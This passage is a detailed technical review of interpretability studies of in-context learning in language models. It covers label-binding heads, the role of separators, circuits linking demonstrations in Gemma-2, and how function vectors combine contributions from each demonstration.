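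The invented head that gave each "bar" 45 per cent of its attention shows how to tell these apart. If "foo" and "bar" trade places throughout the prompt, the head's scores stay the same because the sentences haven't moved. It reads from the same two positions and copies "foo" instead. If the labels stay as they were but "We laughed all the way home" becomes a complaint, the score of the "foo" after it rises from 0 to 3. That position then gets 31 per cent of the attention, the two "bar" tokens get 63 per cent between them, and the head copies a good deal of "foo" along with "bar".

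The real results for Qwen3-4B follow this pattern. The last two rows of the table show the effects of patching the eight later heads that Gao and Gao call the sharpest readers. One patch takes only the keys at the label tokens from the twin, and the other takes only the values. The figures are changes in the margin, in nats.

| Patch | Labels exchanged | One sentence changed to the other class |
|---|---|---|
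| Whole twin prompt | −7.18 | −2.87 |
| Values of the eight heads | −2.16 | +0.10 |
| Keys of the eight heads | +0.56 | −0.55 |

Eight heads account for only part of either effect. When Gao and Gao patched the values at the label tokens for every head in layers 21 to 29, they reproduced 86 per cent of the effect of exchanging the labels. In Qwen, each group of four heads shares keys and values, so those nine layers contain 72 groups. Three of the groups carry about half the effect, and a single group in layer 24 carries a quarter. The residual stream at a label token starts with the label, so the label's presence there is expected. These results also show that the model reads the label through values, in the upper layers, and mostly through a few groups of heads.

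The sentence change is more informative because the label token is identical in both twins. Patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced −2.35 of the −2.87 nats. In their text, Gao and Gao attribute the −2.35 to the keys, but their table of effects describes the same patch as keys and values together. The separate patches to the eight heads are therefore better evidence that the class works through keys, but they account for about a fifth of the effect. Patching all the keys without the values would show whether the rest of the effect also works through keys.

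The effect of changing a sentence also varies a lot between models, and was −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 but only −0.23 in Llama. To locate the information, Gao and Gao patched Llama's label tokens one band of layers at a time. Patching layers 7 to 13 had an effect of −0.15 nats, as did patching layers 14 to 20, against −0.02 for the layers below and −0.04 for those above. They conclude that the model has not yet written the class into the label token in the earliest layers and has finished reading it by the last ones. The effects of the two middle bands add up to more than the whole effect, so they can't be entirely separate shares of it.

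The same-class control moved Qwen's margin by only +0.08 nats, and no patch from that twin moved it by more than 0.06. Gao and Gao take this to mean that nothing about the sentence except its class reaches the answer. That goes slightly too far, because the figure is an average over 168 prompts. The wording could raise the margin on one prompt and lower it on another without changing the mean.

A "class" here can be a spelling pattern rather than a concept. In one of their prompts, each sentence is three nonsense words, such as "kludom trolom blidom" or "tratak grodak gridak", and the label depends on whether the words end in "-om" or "-ak".

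### The heads that write the class

Gao and Gao trace the class stored at the label token to about twenty heads, which they call writers, in layers 10 to 23 of Qwen. Each writer attends from the label token to the words of the sentence and adds the sentence's class to the label token's residual stream. This is K-composition, as in the induction head, except that the writers store the class of the preceding sentence instead of the identity of the preceding token.

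No single writer head carries more than 5 per cent of the effect, and the top twenty together carry between 64 and 92 per cent. Removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. We should therefore not put much weight on the exact list of heads. There is better evidence for what they write, which is a single direction per task. The heads push the label token's vector one way along this direction for one class and the opposite way for the other, whichever label the token is. On new data, the push had the expected sign in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. A single sign can separate two classes but not three or more, and the account doesn't extend to binding among many classes.

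The model seems to need the writing to happen gradually. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao added the class direction to the label tokens by hand, on 144 prompts whose classes the model doesn't connect to labels by itself. (They steered the class at the query too.) The gain in margin depended on how they spread the same total amount over the layers:

| Where they added the direction | Normal amount | Double amount |
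|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 only | +0.37 | +0.20 |
| Split over layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 | +0.56 | +0.69 |

They suggest that each layer transforms what the previous layer wrote, and that a single large addition misses this layer-by-layer processing. A more mundane explanation is that a large addition at one layer takes the vector outside the range that later layers normally handle, while four small additions don't. The drop from +0.37 to +0.20 at double the amount would fit either explanation.

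### Rules that never bind

Some rules never work as few-shot tasks in these models, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Gao and Gao's examples include word parity, the third letter of a word and rules about digits. They say the classes "never bind", meaning that the label tokens never acquire a usable key.

Binding fails for classes that a linear probe cannot read at the arrow, such as the parity of a word, which is unreadable at every layer. A probe can read the language of a sentence by layer 8 and its topic or sentiment by layer 13, and these classes do bind. If the network never computes a property in a simple form, the writers have nothing to copy into the label token. Gao and Gao acknowledge that the link between readability and binding is only a correlation across a handful of rules.

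They then supplied the missing information by writing the class direction, at layer 16, into the label tokens of the demonstrations that share the query's class. This raised accuracy from 50 to 71 per cent on parity prompts, from 50 to 71 per cent on a vowel rule, and from 38 to 58 per cent on a rule about questions. Writing it into the label tokens of the wrong class made the answers worse.

The result is easy to over-read, because Gao and Gao wrote the direction at the query as well as at the label tokens. They knew which demonstrations matched the query, and marked those and the query to match. The model therefore used a match that the researchers had worked out, rather than learning parity from the prompt. This shows that the later heads still function on such prompts when the direction is present at both the label tokens and the query. Writing only at the label tokens, only at the query,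 or along a random direction changed the result by no more than 0.1. Gao and Gao don't give a unit for that figure, and if it is a proportion of correct answers, 0.1 is half the gain from writing in both places.

With both sides marked, 29 per cent of the parity answers were still wrong, so a missing key may not be the only problem.

### Does the separator carry the sentence?

According to Cho and colleagues, information from a sentence reaches its label through the colon. Bakalova and colleagues dispute this. In their circuits for capitals, past tenses and three other short tasks, information moves directly from the input to the output, and the circuits don't include the separators inside or between the demonstrations.

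Bakalova and colleagues contrast a tab with the word "label", but the two teams' prompts also differ in other ways. Cho and colleagues use "Label:" as the example in their introduction, while the templates they list for their experiments have "sentiment:", "target:" or "topic:" before the label. Their inputs are also whole sentences. A model may well summarise a long sentence at the token after it but not need to do so for a single word like "France".

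We would also expect to find the class at the separator even if no label token retrieved it from there, because the model predicts the label at that position. In the second demonstration, for example, the model predicts whether the review is positive at the colon in "sentiment:", just as it does at the end of the prompt. Finding the class at the colon is therefore weak evidence that label tokens retrieve it from there.

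Cho and colleagues did cut the connections, by setting attention to zero in Llama 3 8B. The model scored 68.6 per cent with four demonstrations and 50.7 with none. These are the losses from cutting each link in every layer, in percentage points:

| Link cut | Loss | Loss from random cuts of the same number |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration sentences to their colons | 30.6 | 1.6 |
| Colons to their labels | 3.4 | 0.2 |
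| Colons to later colons | 1.6 | 0.7 |

All three losses exceed those from random cuts, but they don't fit together well. If colons matter because labels take information from them, cutting the second link should hurt about as much as cutting the first, but the loss is only a ninth as large. Information may leave the colons by several routes, so that when one is cut, another can replace it. The first cut might also do more than remove information, since it lowers accuracy to 38 per cent, well below the score with no demonstrations, which means the damaged demonstrations are misleading the model.

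Another of Cho and colleagues' experiments gives some support to the idea that losing the template causes part of the damage. When they deleted all the separators and field names from a set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent to 51.0, which is chance. Changing the colon to "@" left it at 91.4, while "hello" lowered it to 78.9 and "positive" to 71.5. The model clearly needs something to mark where the parts of a demonstration begin and end, and a neutral symbol does this as well as a colon. However, the model could still be encoding the sentence at the "@" instead of the colon.

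With ten demonstrations, the cut that Bakalova and colleagues made lowered accuracy on capitals from 88 to 85 per cent in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and left it at 90 in the nine-billion version. With one demonstration, the small model's accuracy fell from 80 to 62 per cent on capitals and from 62 to 41 on past tenses. The cut also lowered accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent when seven of the ten past-tense demonstrations used verbs like "put", whose past tense looks the same as the present. The cut leaves the template intact, so these losses must involve content. Separators can therefore carry content in Gemma-2, but the model mostly doesn't need it when there are plenty of clear demonstrations.

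Gao and Gao's prompts fall between the two designs, with whole sentences as inputs and a bare arrow as the separator. Their writer heads attend to the words of the sentence, which favours a direct route from sentence to label even for sentence classification. But Gao and Gao did not cut the connection from the arrow to the label, and in the one prompt they traced in full, heads wrote more at the arrows and labels than at the words of the sentences in every layer. A better test would use Cho and colleagues' templates and replace only what the label token reads from the colon, using activations from a matching prompt whose sentence belongs to the other class. None of the three teams reports running this test.

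## How earlier demonstrations change the representation of later ones

At "Nairobi" in the list of capitals, the model's attention can read from the two earlier countries and their capitals, whereas "Paris" has only "France" before it. The same pair of words could therefore produce a different vector at its label token as the third demonstration than as the first. Bakalova and colleagues call this change contextualization. They found that Gemma-2 performs badly without it on some tasks, but that removing it makes little difference on others.

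Each demonstration's representation can be influenced by earlier demonstrations but not later ones. *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning* (2023) treats this as a weakness of few-shot prompts. Letting each position attend in both directions made performance much worse, because the model had learned to predict text only from what comes before. The paper instead copies every demonstration except the first to the front, so that demonstrations 1, 2, 3 become 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and the first now follows copies of the other two.

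### A circuit without links between demonstrations

Bakalova and colleagues chose five tasks that the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 does well when given ten demonstrations: copying a word, capitalising it, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, and naming an athlete's sport. They cut connections as in their test of separators, by replacing keys and values with those from a prompt of random words. They treated an input or output that spans several tokens as one position.

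They began with the circuit described earlier, which keeps only the connections from inputs to their own outputs, and from the outputs and the query to the final tab. This circuit processes each demonstration separately, so information can pass to "Nairobi" from "Kenya" but not from the first two lines. They then added connections between demonstrations, one group at a time. The table gives the accuracy in per cent with ten demonstrations, on 100 queries per task.

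| Task | Full model | Isolated demonstrations | With input-to-input links | With output-to-output links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 96 | 95 | 100 |
| Past tense | 99 | 93 | 95 | 94 |
| Sport | 91 | 80 | 88 | 82 |
| Capitals | 88 | 41 | 81 | 61 |
| Capitalisation | 99 | 55 | 53 | 97 |

The isolated circuit keeps 88 to 96 per cent of the full model's accuracy on the first three tasks, but only 47 per cent on the capitals task and 56 per cent on the capitalisation task. The capitals task mostly needs links between countries. The capitalisation task needs links between the capitalised words, and links between the lower-case words do not help.

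Links from outputs to later inputs, such as from "Paris" to "Japan", work as well as links between countries, raising accuracy on capitals to 82 per cent. Bakalova and colleagues preferred the links between countries because they leave fewer routes to trace. They acknowledge that they were looking for a small sufficient circuit rather than every link the model uses, so their circuit for capitals is one of at least two that work about equally well.

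The copying task uses the isolated circuit unchanged. The capitalisation circuit adds links from every output to all later outputs. The circuits for the other three tasks link each input only to the next input, and each output only to the next output, so information from "Paris" can reach "Nairobi" only through "Tokyo". With ten demonstrations, these circuits recover at least 90 per cent of the full model's accuracy on every task.

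These circuits do less well on shorter prompts. With five demonstrations, the circuit for capitals scores 66 per cent against 85 for the full model, and the circuit for past tenses scores 75 against 93. Other parts of the model must contribute more at that length. On the past-tense task with ten demonstrations, adding the links raises the isolated circuit's score by only one point, so contextualization can explain little of the performance on ordinary prompts of that kind.

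Bakalova and colleagues tested the same circuits in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Capitalisation depends on the links even more in these models. The isolated circuit scores 16 per cent in the 9-billion model and 34 per cent in the 27-billion one, and adding the output-to-output links raises these scores to 97 and 90 per cent. On the country-capital task, however, the larger models do much better without links, scoring 78 and 80 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for the full models. Perhaps a larger model can recognise "Kenya, Nairobi" as a country and its capital without information from neighbouring demonstrations.

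Cutting links in a trained model doesn't show whether few-shot learning needs them or whether that model merely came to rely on them, so Bakalova and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch with some links missing throughout. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and each output was a weighted sum of them. The models had to infer the weights from the 10 to 40 pairs in the prompt. With isolated demonstrations, the models did far better than chance, but shallow ones did much worse than models with all their links. Adding output-to-output links closed most or all of the gap. The gap was smaller for deeper models, possibly because they have more layers in which to process the demonstrations at the final position. The task is very different from language, but the results suggest that the links are useful in themselves.

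### What the links carry

Once they had the circuits, Bakalova and colleagues replaced only some of the information on each link. To test the link from "Paris" to "Tokyo", for example, they could compute the keys and values at "Paris" from a prompt with any of these changes:

- a random word in place of "Paris", which is no longer a capital
- another capital, such as "London", which no longer fits "France"
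- another correct pair, such as "Canada" and "Ottawa"

If only the first change lowers accuracy, the link carries information about the kind of output. If the second does too, the link also carries some information about how the input relates to the output. If all three changes lower accuracy, the answer depends on the particular words.

In the capitals task, the only change that lowered accuracy significantly was putting random words on the output-to-output links. These links therefore pass on to later demonstrations, in effect, the information that the outputs are capitals, or at least cities. In the capitalisation task with three demonstrations, the links carry more than the kind of output. Random lower-case words lowered the circuit's accuracy from 89 per cent to 56, and capitalised words that didn't match their inputs lowered it to 81. With ten demonstrations, only the kind of output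 affected accuracy.

The input-to-input links carry information about what kind of input it is. In the capitals task, replacing earlier countries with other countries made no difference, but replacing them with random words did. In the past-tense and sports tasks, cutting these links had no significant effect, even though they are part of the chosen circuits.

The particular words didn't matter in any of these tests. The model may still pass them on, and a probe might well find "Paris" in the vector at "Tokyo", but if so, nothing that affects the answer seems to use it.

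When the links no longer carried information about the kind of input or output, the model often copied a word from the prompt. On the capitals task, for example, it might answer "Peru" with "Peru". Bakalova and colleagues suggest that the repeated layout of tabs and line breaks, which remained, may be enough to trigger copying. Information about the kind of input could help when a word is ambiguous. One of their sample prompts pairs "Georgia" with "Tbilisi", but "Georgia" could also mean the American state. If the line above is about Moldova, the country is the better guess even before the model processes "Tbilisi". This example is only an illustration, since nobody tested that pair separately.

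The connections from the outputs to the final tab carry different information. Pairs such as France and London, which have the right kinds of word but the wrong relation, were enough to make the model fail on four of the five tasks, all except sports. So demonstrations mostly pass information about the kinds of word involved to later demonstrations, and information about the task to the final tab.

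The last input-to-input link runs from "Kenya" to the query, "Peru", so some of this contextualization changes the query rather than a demonstration. With a single demonstration, this is the only such link, and adding it to the isolated circuit raised accuracy on capitals from 23 to 46 per cent.

Information passed between countries can therefore reach the final tab by two routes. It can go from country to country up to the query and then to the final tab, or from one country to the next, then to that country's capital, and then to the final tab. Bakalova and colleagues separated the two routes by taking the keys and values for only one of them from a prompt in which random words replaced the earlier countries.

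| Where the final tab sees the effect of random earlier countries | Accuracy, 3 demonstrations | Accuracy, 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 79% | 80% |
| At the query | 58% | 73% |
| At the capitals | 70% | 65% |

With other countries instead of random words, accuracy stayed between 77 and 80 per cent throughout. So both routes matter, and both carry the information that the inputs are countries. The query route looks more important with three demonstrations, and the route through the capitals looks more important with ten, but with 100 queries a difference of seven or nine points could be partly due to chance.

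### Demonstrations that fit two tasks

Contextualization matters most when a demonstration is ambiguous by itself. A demonstration with the verb "put" fits both forming the past tense and copying, because the past tense of "put" is also "put". Bakalova and colleagues collected 20 such verbs and placed them at random positions among ordinary verbs such as "give", whose past tense is "gave". The query was an ordinary verb, so copying it would be wrong.

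| Ambiguous demonstrations out of ten | Full model | Isolated demonstrations | With links to the next demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 80% | 93% |
| 7 | 95% | 56% | 68% |

Ambiguous verbs barely affect the full model's accuracy, even when they outnumber the clear ones by more than two to one. They do lower the isolated circuit's accuracy, and most of its errors are copies of the query. Three clear demonstrations seem to be enough for the full model, but one is not. When only one of three demonstrations was clear, which is nearly the same proportion, the full model scored only 66 per cent and the isolated circuit 34 per cent.

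Here, links from each demonstration to the next recover only a third of the lost accuracy. The earlier test of cutting the separators showed that they matter too. Bakalova and colleagues had to build a larger circuit, which scored 90 per cent. In it, information passes from each output to all later outputs and tabs, and from tab to tab.

They considered two explanations of what the links do:

1. The ambiguous demonstrations change. After reading "give, gave", the model represents "put, put" as a past tense instead of a copy.
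2. The clear demonstrations change. After reading several pairs like "put, put", the model represents "give, gave" in a way that can override them.

Both could be true. To compare the two, the researchers replaced the keys and values that the final tab reads from one group of demonstrations with those from prompts in which all ten demonstrations were ambiguous or all ten were clear. The replacements therefore don't reflect a mixed prompt.

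| Demonstrations patched | Source of the patch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous | All-ambiguous prompt | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous | All-clear prompt | 94% |
| The three clear | All-ambiguous prompt | 2% |
| The three clear | All-clear prompt | 46% |

The second row is evidence against the first explanation. If the representations of the seven ambiguous demonstrations contained useful information from the clear ones, removing that information should have hurt performance, but it didn't. The fourth row is further evidence, because the model still fails almost every time even though those representations keep any information they got from the clear demonstrations.

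The last row is the best evidence for the second explanation. The patched vectors come from clear demonstrations, which should all indicate the past tense, yet accuracy halves. A clear demonstration from an unambiguous prompt is evidently less useful here than one that followed some ambiguous pairs. Bakalova and colleagues reject the first explanation and say their results are what the second would predict, which seems right for this task and this model.

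The patches don't show what the clear demonstrations gain. Their vectors might indicate the past tense more strongly, or the final tab might attend to them more. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the second possibility. It reports that the clear demonstrations' share of attention from FV heads rises from 32 to 61 per cent when demonstrations can attend to one another.

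If the second explanation is right, a prompt that opens with its three clear pairs should be much harder than one that ends with them, because only ambiguous demonstrations that come before a clear one can affect its representation. With random positions, all three clear pairs come first in only one prompt out of 120, so that case has almost no effect on the average accuracy. A test would also have to account for models' general tendency to give recent demonstrations more weight.

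### Are there previous-demonstration heads?

All of this requires information to move between positions, so some heads must read from earlier demonstrations while the model processes later ones. "Previous-demonstration head" is a convenient description of such a head, but it is not an established name, and none of the few-shot circuit papers discussed here uses it as one.

| Head | Where it acts | What it reads |
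|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Any token | The token immediately before |
| Induction head | A token that has occurred before | Whatever followed the earlier occurrence |
| FV head | The last token of the prompt | Mostly the outputs of the demonstrations |
| Previous-demonstration head | Tokens of a later demonstration | An earlier demonstration |

Unlike the other heads, FV heads are identified by their effect rather than by where they attend. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports ablations on 12 models showing that few-shot performance depends mainly on FV heads rather than induction heads, especially in larger models.

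An attention pattern alone would also be too weak a criterion for identifying previous-demonstration heads. At the second tab in the list of capitals, an ordinary induction head attends to "Paris" because "Paris" came after the first tab. It reads from an earlier demonstration, but perhaps only to predict the next word. To count as a previous-demonstration head, a head should also write something at the later demonstration that affects the final answer.

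Bakalova and colleagues went some way towards finding such heads. Gemma-2 2B has only 208 heads, but each of them can act at every position, and testing every combination by patching would take very long. They estimated the effects from gradients instead. The gradient says how fast the loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) changes as each number in a head's output changes. The score of a head at a position is

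importance = average over prompts of |(clean output − corrupted output) · gradient|.

Suppose a head's output is two numbers, (2.0, 1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.0) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.3). The difference between the outputs is (1.5, 0), its dot product with the gradient is −0.6, and the importance is 0.6. So replacing the clean output with the corrupted one should change the loss by roughly 0.6 nats.

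Starting from the circuits between positions, they replaced the lowest-scoring fifth of the heads, rescored the rest, and repeated this until the loss had more than doubled or accuracy had fallen by more than 10 per cent. They then pruned the connections between the remaining heads in a similar way. On prompts with three demonstrations, the surviving links between demonstrations are mostly in the lower half of the layers, and those to the final tab are mostly in the middle and upper layers.

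Two individual heads also stand out. In the capitals task, head 1 in layer 12 links the first capital to the second, the second to the third, and the third country to the query. It also links the second output to the third in the past-tense and sports tasks. In the capitalisation task, head 4 in layer 13 makes that link. Both heads are among the ten strongest FV heads for these tasks, and at the final tab, both read from outputs.

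A head has the same weights at every position, so it probably doesn't do something completely different at each one. A head that gathers outputs at the final tab may well gather them at later outputs too. If so, "previous-demonstration head" and "FV head" would sometimes describe the same head at different points in the prompt, and it makes little sense to look for two separate sets of heads.

However, the scores are weak evidence about any single head. They estimate the effect of a complete replacement by extrapolating linearly from a tiny change. They also use absolute values, so a head that makes the answer worse scores as highly as one that improves it. Bakalova and colleagues did not try to interpret what single heads do, or check the between-demonstration links of head 1 in layer 12 by cutting only those links. That check would take little work, because it requires changing only what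 this head reads at "Tokyo" when it acts at "Nairobi".

Even a positive result might only reflect how close the demonstrations are to each other. If every word in the list of capitals is one token, each capital comes four tokens after the last one. A head that spreads its attention over the last several tokens would then link neighbouring demonstrations without responding to demonstrations as such. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found heads like this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, along with a head in layer 13 that always attends to the previous token. When the researchers ablated the layer 13 head, a later induction head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right context. The researchers suggest that several previous-token heads in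 successive layers can pass distant context forward step by step.

Such a chain can't carry information between the demonstrations in Bakalova and colleagues' standard circuits, because it would have to pass through the tabs and line breaks, where these circuits cut the connections. A head that attends to several previous tokens at once could still do so, since it can skip the separators. Varying the length of the demonstrations would help test this, because a head with a fixed window would no longer reach the previous output as the distance grows.

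Other candidates come from a task with random words. Each demonstration has three words, and the third repeats either the first ("lamp, river, lamp") or the second ("lamp, river, river"). *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that begins with "symbol abstraction heads", which act at the third word and attend to the word it repeats. Their attention was more focused in the second demonstration than in the first. The first demonstration may have caused this, but so may the second's later position in the prompt, and attention patterns can't separate these explanations. In either case, the abstraction heads attend within their own demonstration, so any information from the previous one must reach them through another head.

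Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied the same task in Gemma-2 2B and found the main abstraction heads in layers 6 and 8. These heads are already active with one demonstration, when there are no earlier demonstrations. Wessel then patched activations from prompts with ten demonstrations into prompts with one. The single demonstration was identical to the last of the ten, so its third word differed between the two runs only in position and preceding context, which nearly isolates the effect of contextualization.

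Patching three groups of heads together raised accuracy on the first rule from 17 to 88 per cent. Two of these groups act at the query, and patching only the group that retrieves the answer word raised accuracy to 67 per cent. The combined result is therefore only weak evidence of how much the changed representation of the demonstration contributed.

In Gemma-2 9B, the heads that carry the "+1" in off-by-one addition show a periodic pattern, and at the final equals sign they read the answers to earlier sums. If they also do this at the earlier equals signs, they would be carrying information from earlier demonstrations into later ones. But Ye and colleagues found these heads through their effect at the final equals sign, and their tests don't show whether anything the heads write earlier in the prompt has an effect.

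Gao and Gao call their writer heads "contextualisation heads", which is confusing because these heads read the sentence in their own demonstration rather than earlier demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label token to earlier copies of the same label, and ablating them weakens a signal at the query that some label has repeated. These are the best-tested heads that link one demonstration to another, but they depend on exact repetition, so they can't explain how Gemma-2 links the demonstrations in a list of capitals, where no capital appears twice.

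## How the demonstrations add up to a task representation

To complete the list of capitals, the model has to get the relation between a country and its capital to the final tab, in a form it can apply to "Peru". The leading candidate for that form is a function vector. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model compresses the demonstrations into one vector, which then makes the model perform the task on the query. The main evidence is that adding such a vector to a prompt without demonstrations can make the model do the task. The vector also works on queries it wasn't extracted from, so it can't simply contain the answer.

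### Finding the heads and testing the vector

Todd and colleagues build the vector from the outputs of a few attention heads, and they choose the heads by a causal score:

1. Run the model on many intact prompts for one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so that France might go with Tokyo and Japan with Nairobi.
3. Run the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1, and see how much more probable the correct answer becomes.

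score of a head = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

If "Lima" has a probability of 0.20 on a shuffled prompt and 0.26 after the replacement, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Researchers average this score over many prompts and call the top-scoring heads FV heads. Shuffling keeps the countries and capitals but mismatches them. A head that only signals that some capital comes next should therefore score low, and the top-scoring heads should be ones that carry the relation between country and capital.

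The number of FV heads is a choice. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang and colleagues use 20 of the 208 heads in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and 70 of the 1,472 in the largest version. Earlier work mostly averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts. Wang and colleagues instead compute a function vector for each prompt p, which lets them ask what each demonstration contributes:

v(p) = sum of the outputs of the FV heads at the last token of p.

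To test a vector, they add it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt such as "Peru" and a tab, with no demonstrations:

h ← h + α · v(p).

They try several layers and a range of strengths α (up to 25 for the small Gemma-2) and report the best accuracy. This measures what the vector can do under favourable conditions, which isn't the same as its contribution in a normal run. The vector can even produce higher accuracy than the demonstrations, as some results on addition will show.

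### One vector per demonstration

To isolate one demonstration's contribution, Wang and colleagues let the last token attend only to that demonstration and the query, then add up the outputs of the FV heads. Doing this for each of the n demonstrations gives the vectors v₁ to vₙ. They then look for weights that reproduce the function vector of the whole prompt:

v(p) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

The same weights have to work for every prompt in a batch, so w₂ applies to the second position in the prompt, whichever pair is there.

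Suppose a vector has only two numbers, one for "past tense" and one for "copy the input". The demonstration "give, gave" might produce (4, 0), and the ambiguous "put, put" might produce (2, 2). With weights of 0.5 each, the weighted sum is (3, 1). If the prompt's actual function vector is (2.8, 1.2), the sum matches it closely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). If the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2, the sum becomes (3.6, 0.4), so past tense makes up more of it even though neither demonstration's vector has changed.

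In the small Gemma-2, with three, five or ten demonstrations, the mean cosine similarity between the real vector and the weighted sum was at least 0.925. The mean R², the share of the variation in the real vectors that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875. When Wang and colleagues injected the weighted sum instead of the real vector, it recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

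The structure of attention partly guarantees this result. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so with fixed attention weights it splits exactly into one part per demonstration. But the sum could easily have failed for three reasons. The attention weights depend on the whole prompt. Hiding the other demonstrations from the last token also changes the information it receives in the lower layers, and therefore its queries in the higher ones. Finally, each of the 20 heads divides its attention differently, whereas the fit allows only one weight per position.

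Wang and colleagues also tested the fit with two altered versions of the vectors. Scrambling the vectors' directions brought the cosine similarity close to zero. Using demonstration vectors from other prompts for the same task lowered the fit much less, often leaving the cosine at 0.80 to 0.85 and R² at 0.70 to 0.80. So most of the fit comes from what all demonstrations of a task share, and a smaller part comes from the particular pairs in the prompt. This agrees with Bakalova and colleagues' finding that one country-capital pair can replace another.

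The fit gets worse on longer prompts. With 20 demonstrations of capitals in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.846 and R² was 0.694. Yet injecting the weighted sum on these prompts gave 1.12 times the accuracy of injecting the real vector. On ambiguous past-tense prompts, the fit was better but the ratio was 0.82. Evidently, a close geometric match doesn't reliably predict a vector's effect.

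Demonstrations can also affect each other before their vectors are summed. In the intact model, the vector for the third demonstration already includes whatever that demonstration received from the first two. Only the last step, at the end of the prompt, is close to addition.

### Which demonstrations get the most weight

Wang and colleagues compare the intact model with one in which demonstrations can't attend to one another, to see how contextualization changes the weights. These are the fitted weights for prompts with five demonstrations in the small Gemma-2. They don't quite sum to one. In the past-tense prompts, demonstrations 2 and 4 are clear and the others are ambiguous.

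| Task and model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, isolated demonstrations | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, intact model | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, isolated demonstrations | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

On the past-tense prompts, contextualization raises the combined weight of the two clear demonstrations from 0.52 to 0.89. The weights of individual positions are less certain, because vectors for the same task point in similar directions and the fit can shift weight between them. The published table may also contain an error, since two different tasks have the same five weights to four decimal places.

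The FV heads' attention shows a similar pattern. On ordinary tasks, these heads attend more to recent demonstrations, and contextualization reduces that bias in longer prompts. With ten demonstrations of capitals, contextualization moves the average position of their attention from 5.98 to 5.44, close to the 5.5 that even attention would give. With three demonstrations, the average hardly moves.

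On ambiguous tasks, contextualization instead concentrates attention on the clear demonstrations. The rise from 32 to 61 per cent described earlier was on past-tense prompts where three of the ten demonstrations were clear. An even split would give those three 30 per cent of the attention, so on these prompts attention barely favours them until the demonstrations can attend to one another.

In other settings, the preference for clear demonstrations exists even without contextualization, and Wang and colleagues traced it to the keys. They kept the last token's query fixed and replaced the ambiguous demonstrations' keys with keys from clear ones. The preference disappeared, and attention then depended mostly on position. Giving the clear demonstrations keys from ambiguous ones had a similar effect. Something in a clear demonstration's key must therefore draw the FV heads' attention.

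The heads may be avoiding repeated words rather than favouring clear demonstrations. In four of the five ambiguous tasks, the ambiguous demonstrations are exactly those whose output repeats the input, such as "put, put" or, for English to French, "menu, menu". The fifth task translates English into Japanese, and its ambiguous demonstrations are translations that would also be correct Chinese, so nothing is repeated. Contextualization concentrates attention least on this task. Wang and colleagues measure concentration with normalized entropy, which is 1 when attention is even. With ten demonstrations, it falls by less than 0.02 on the Japanese task, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 on the other four. A direct test would make copying the correct task, with "give, give" as the clear demonstration and "put, put" as the ambiguous one. If the heads still favoured the clear demonstration, avoidance of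 repetition couldn't be the reason.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a preference for clear demonstrations. In their simplified model, one network turns each demonstration into a vector, a single attention head takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a second network combines the average with the query. The prompt follows one of two possible tasks, and a demonstration is ambiguous if it fits both. The model is trained to minimise its prediction error, plus penalties for long vectors and for a second network that reacts too sharply to its input. They argue that in any optimal solution that beats chance, all clear demonstrations of a task produce the same vector, and ambiguous ones get less attention whenever a clear one is present. Intuitively, attention to an ambiguous demonstration pulls the average away from the task's vector. Because the model encodes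 each demonstration separately, it could explain a preference for clear demonstrations when they are isolated, but not why contextualization strengthens that preference.

### Routing and content

Contextualization could improve a function vector by changing where the last token attends (routing) or what it copies from there (content). The weights in the toy example changed the routing, whereas changing the vector for "put, put" from (2, 2) to (3, 1) would change the content.

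To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the queries and keys from either the intact model or the one with isolated demonstrations, and independently took the values from either one. This gives four combinations. F is the accuracy that the resulting function vector achieves when injected. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Isolated values | Contextualized values |
|---|---|---|
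| Isolated queries and keys | F = 0.40 | F = 0.45 |
| Contextualized queries and keys | F = 0.70 | F = 0.80 |

Contextualized routing adds 0.30 with isolated values and 0.35 with contextualized values, so its credit is the average, 0.325. Contextualized values add 0.05 with isolated routing and 0.10 with contextualized routing, so their credit is 0.075. These credits are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint gain without favouring whichever change comes first. They always sum to the total gain, here 0.40.

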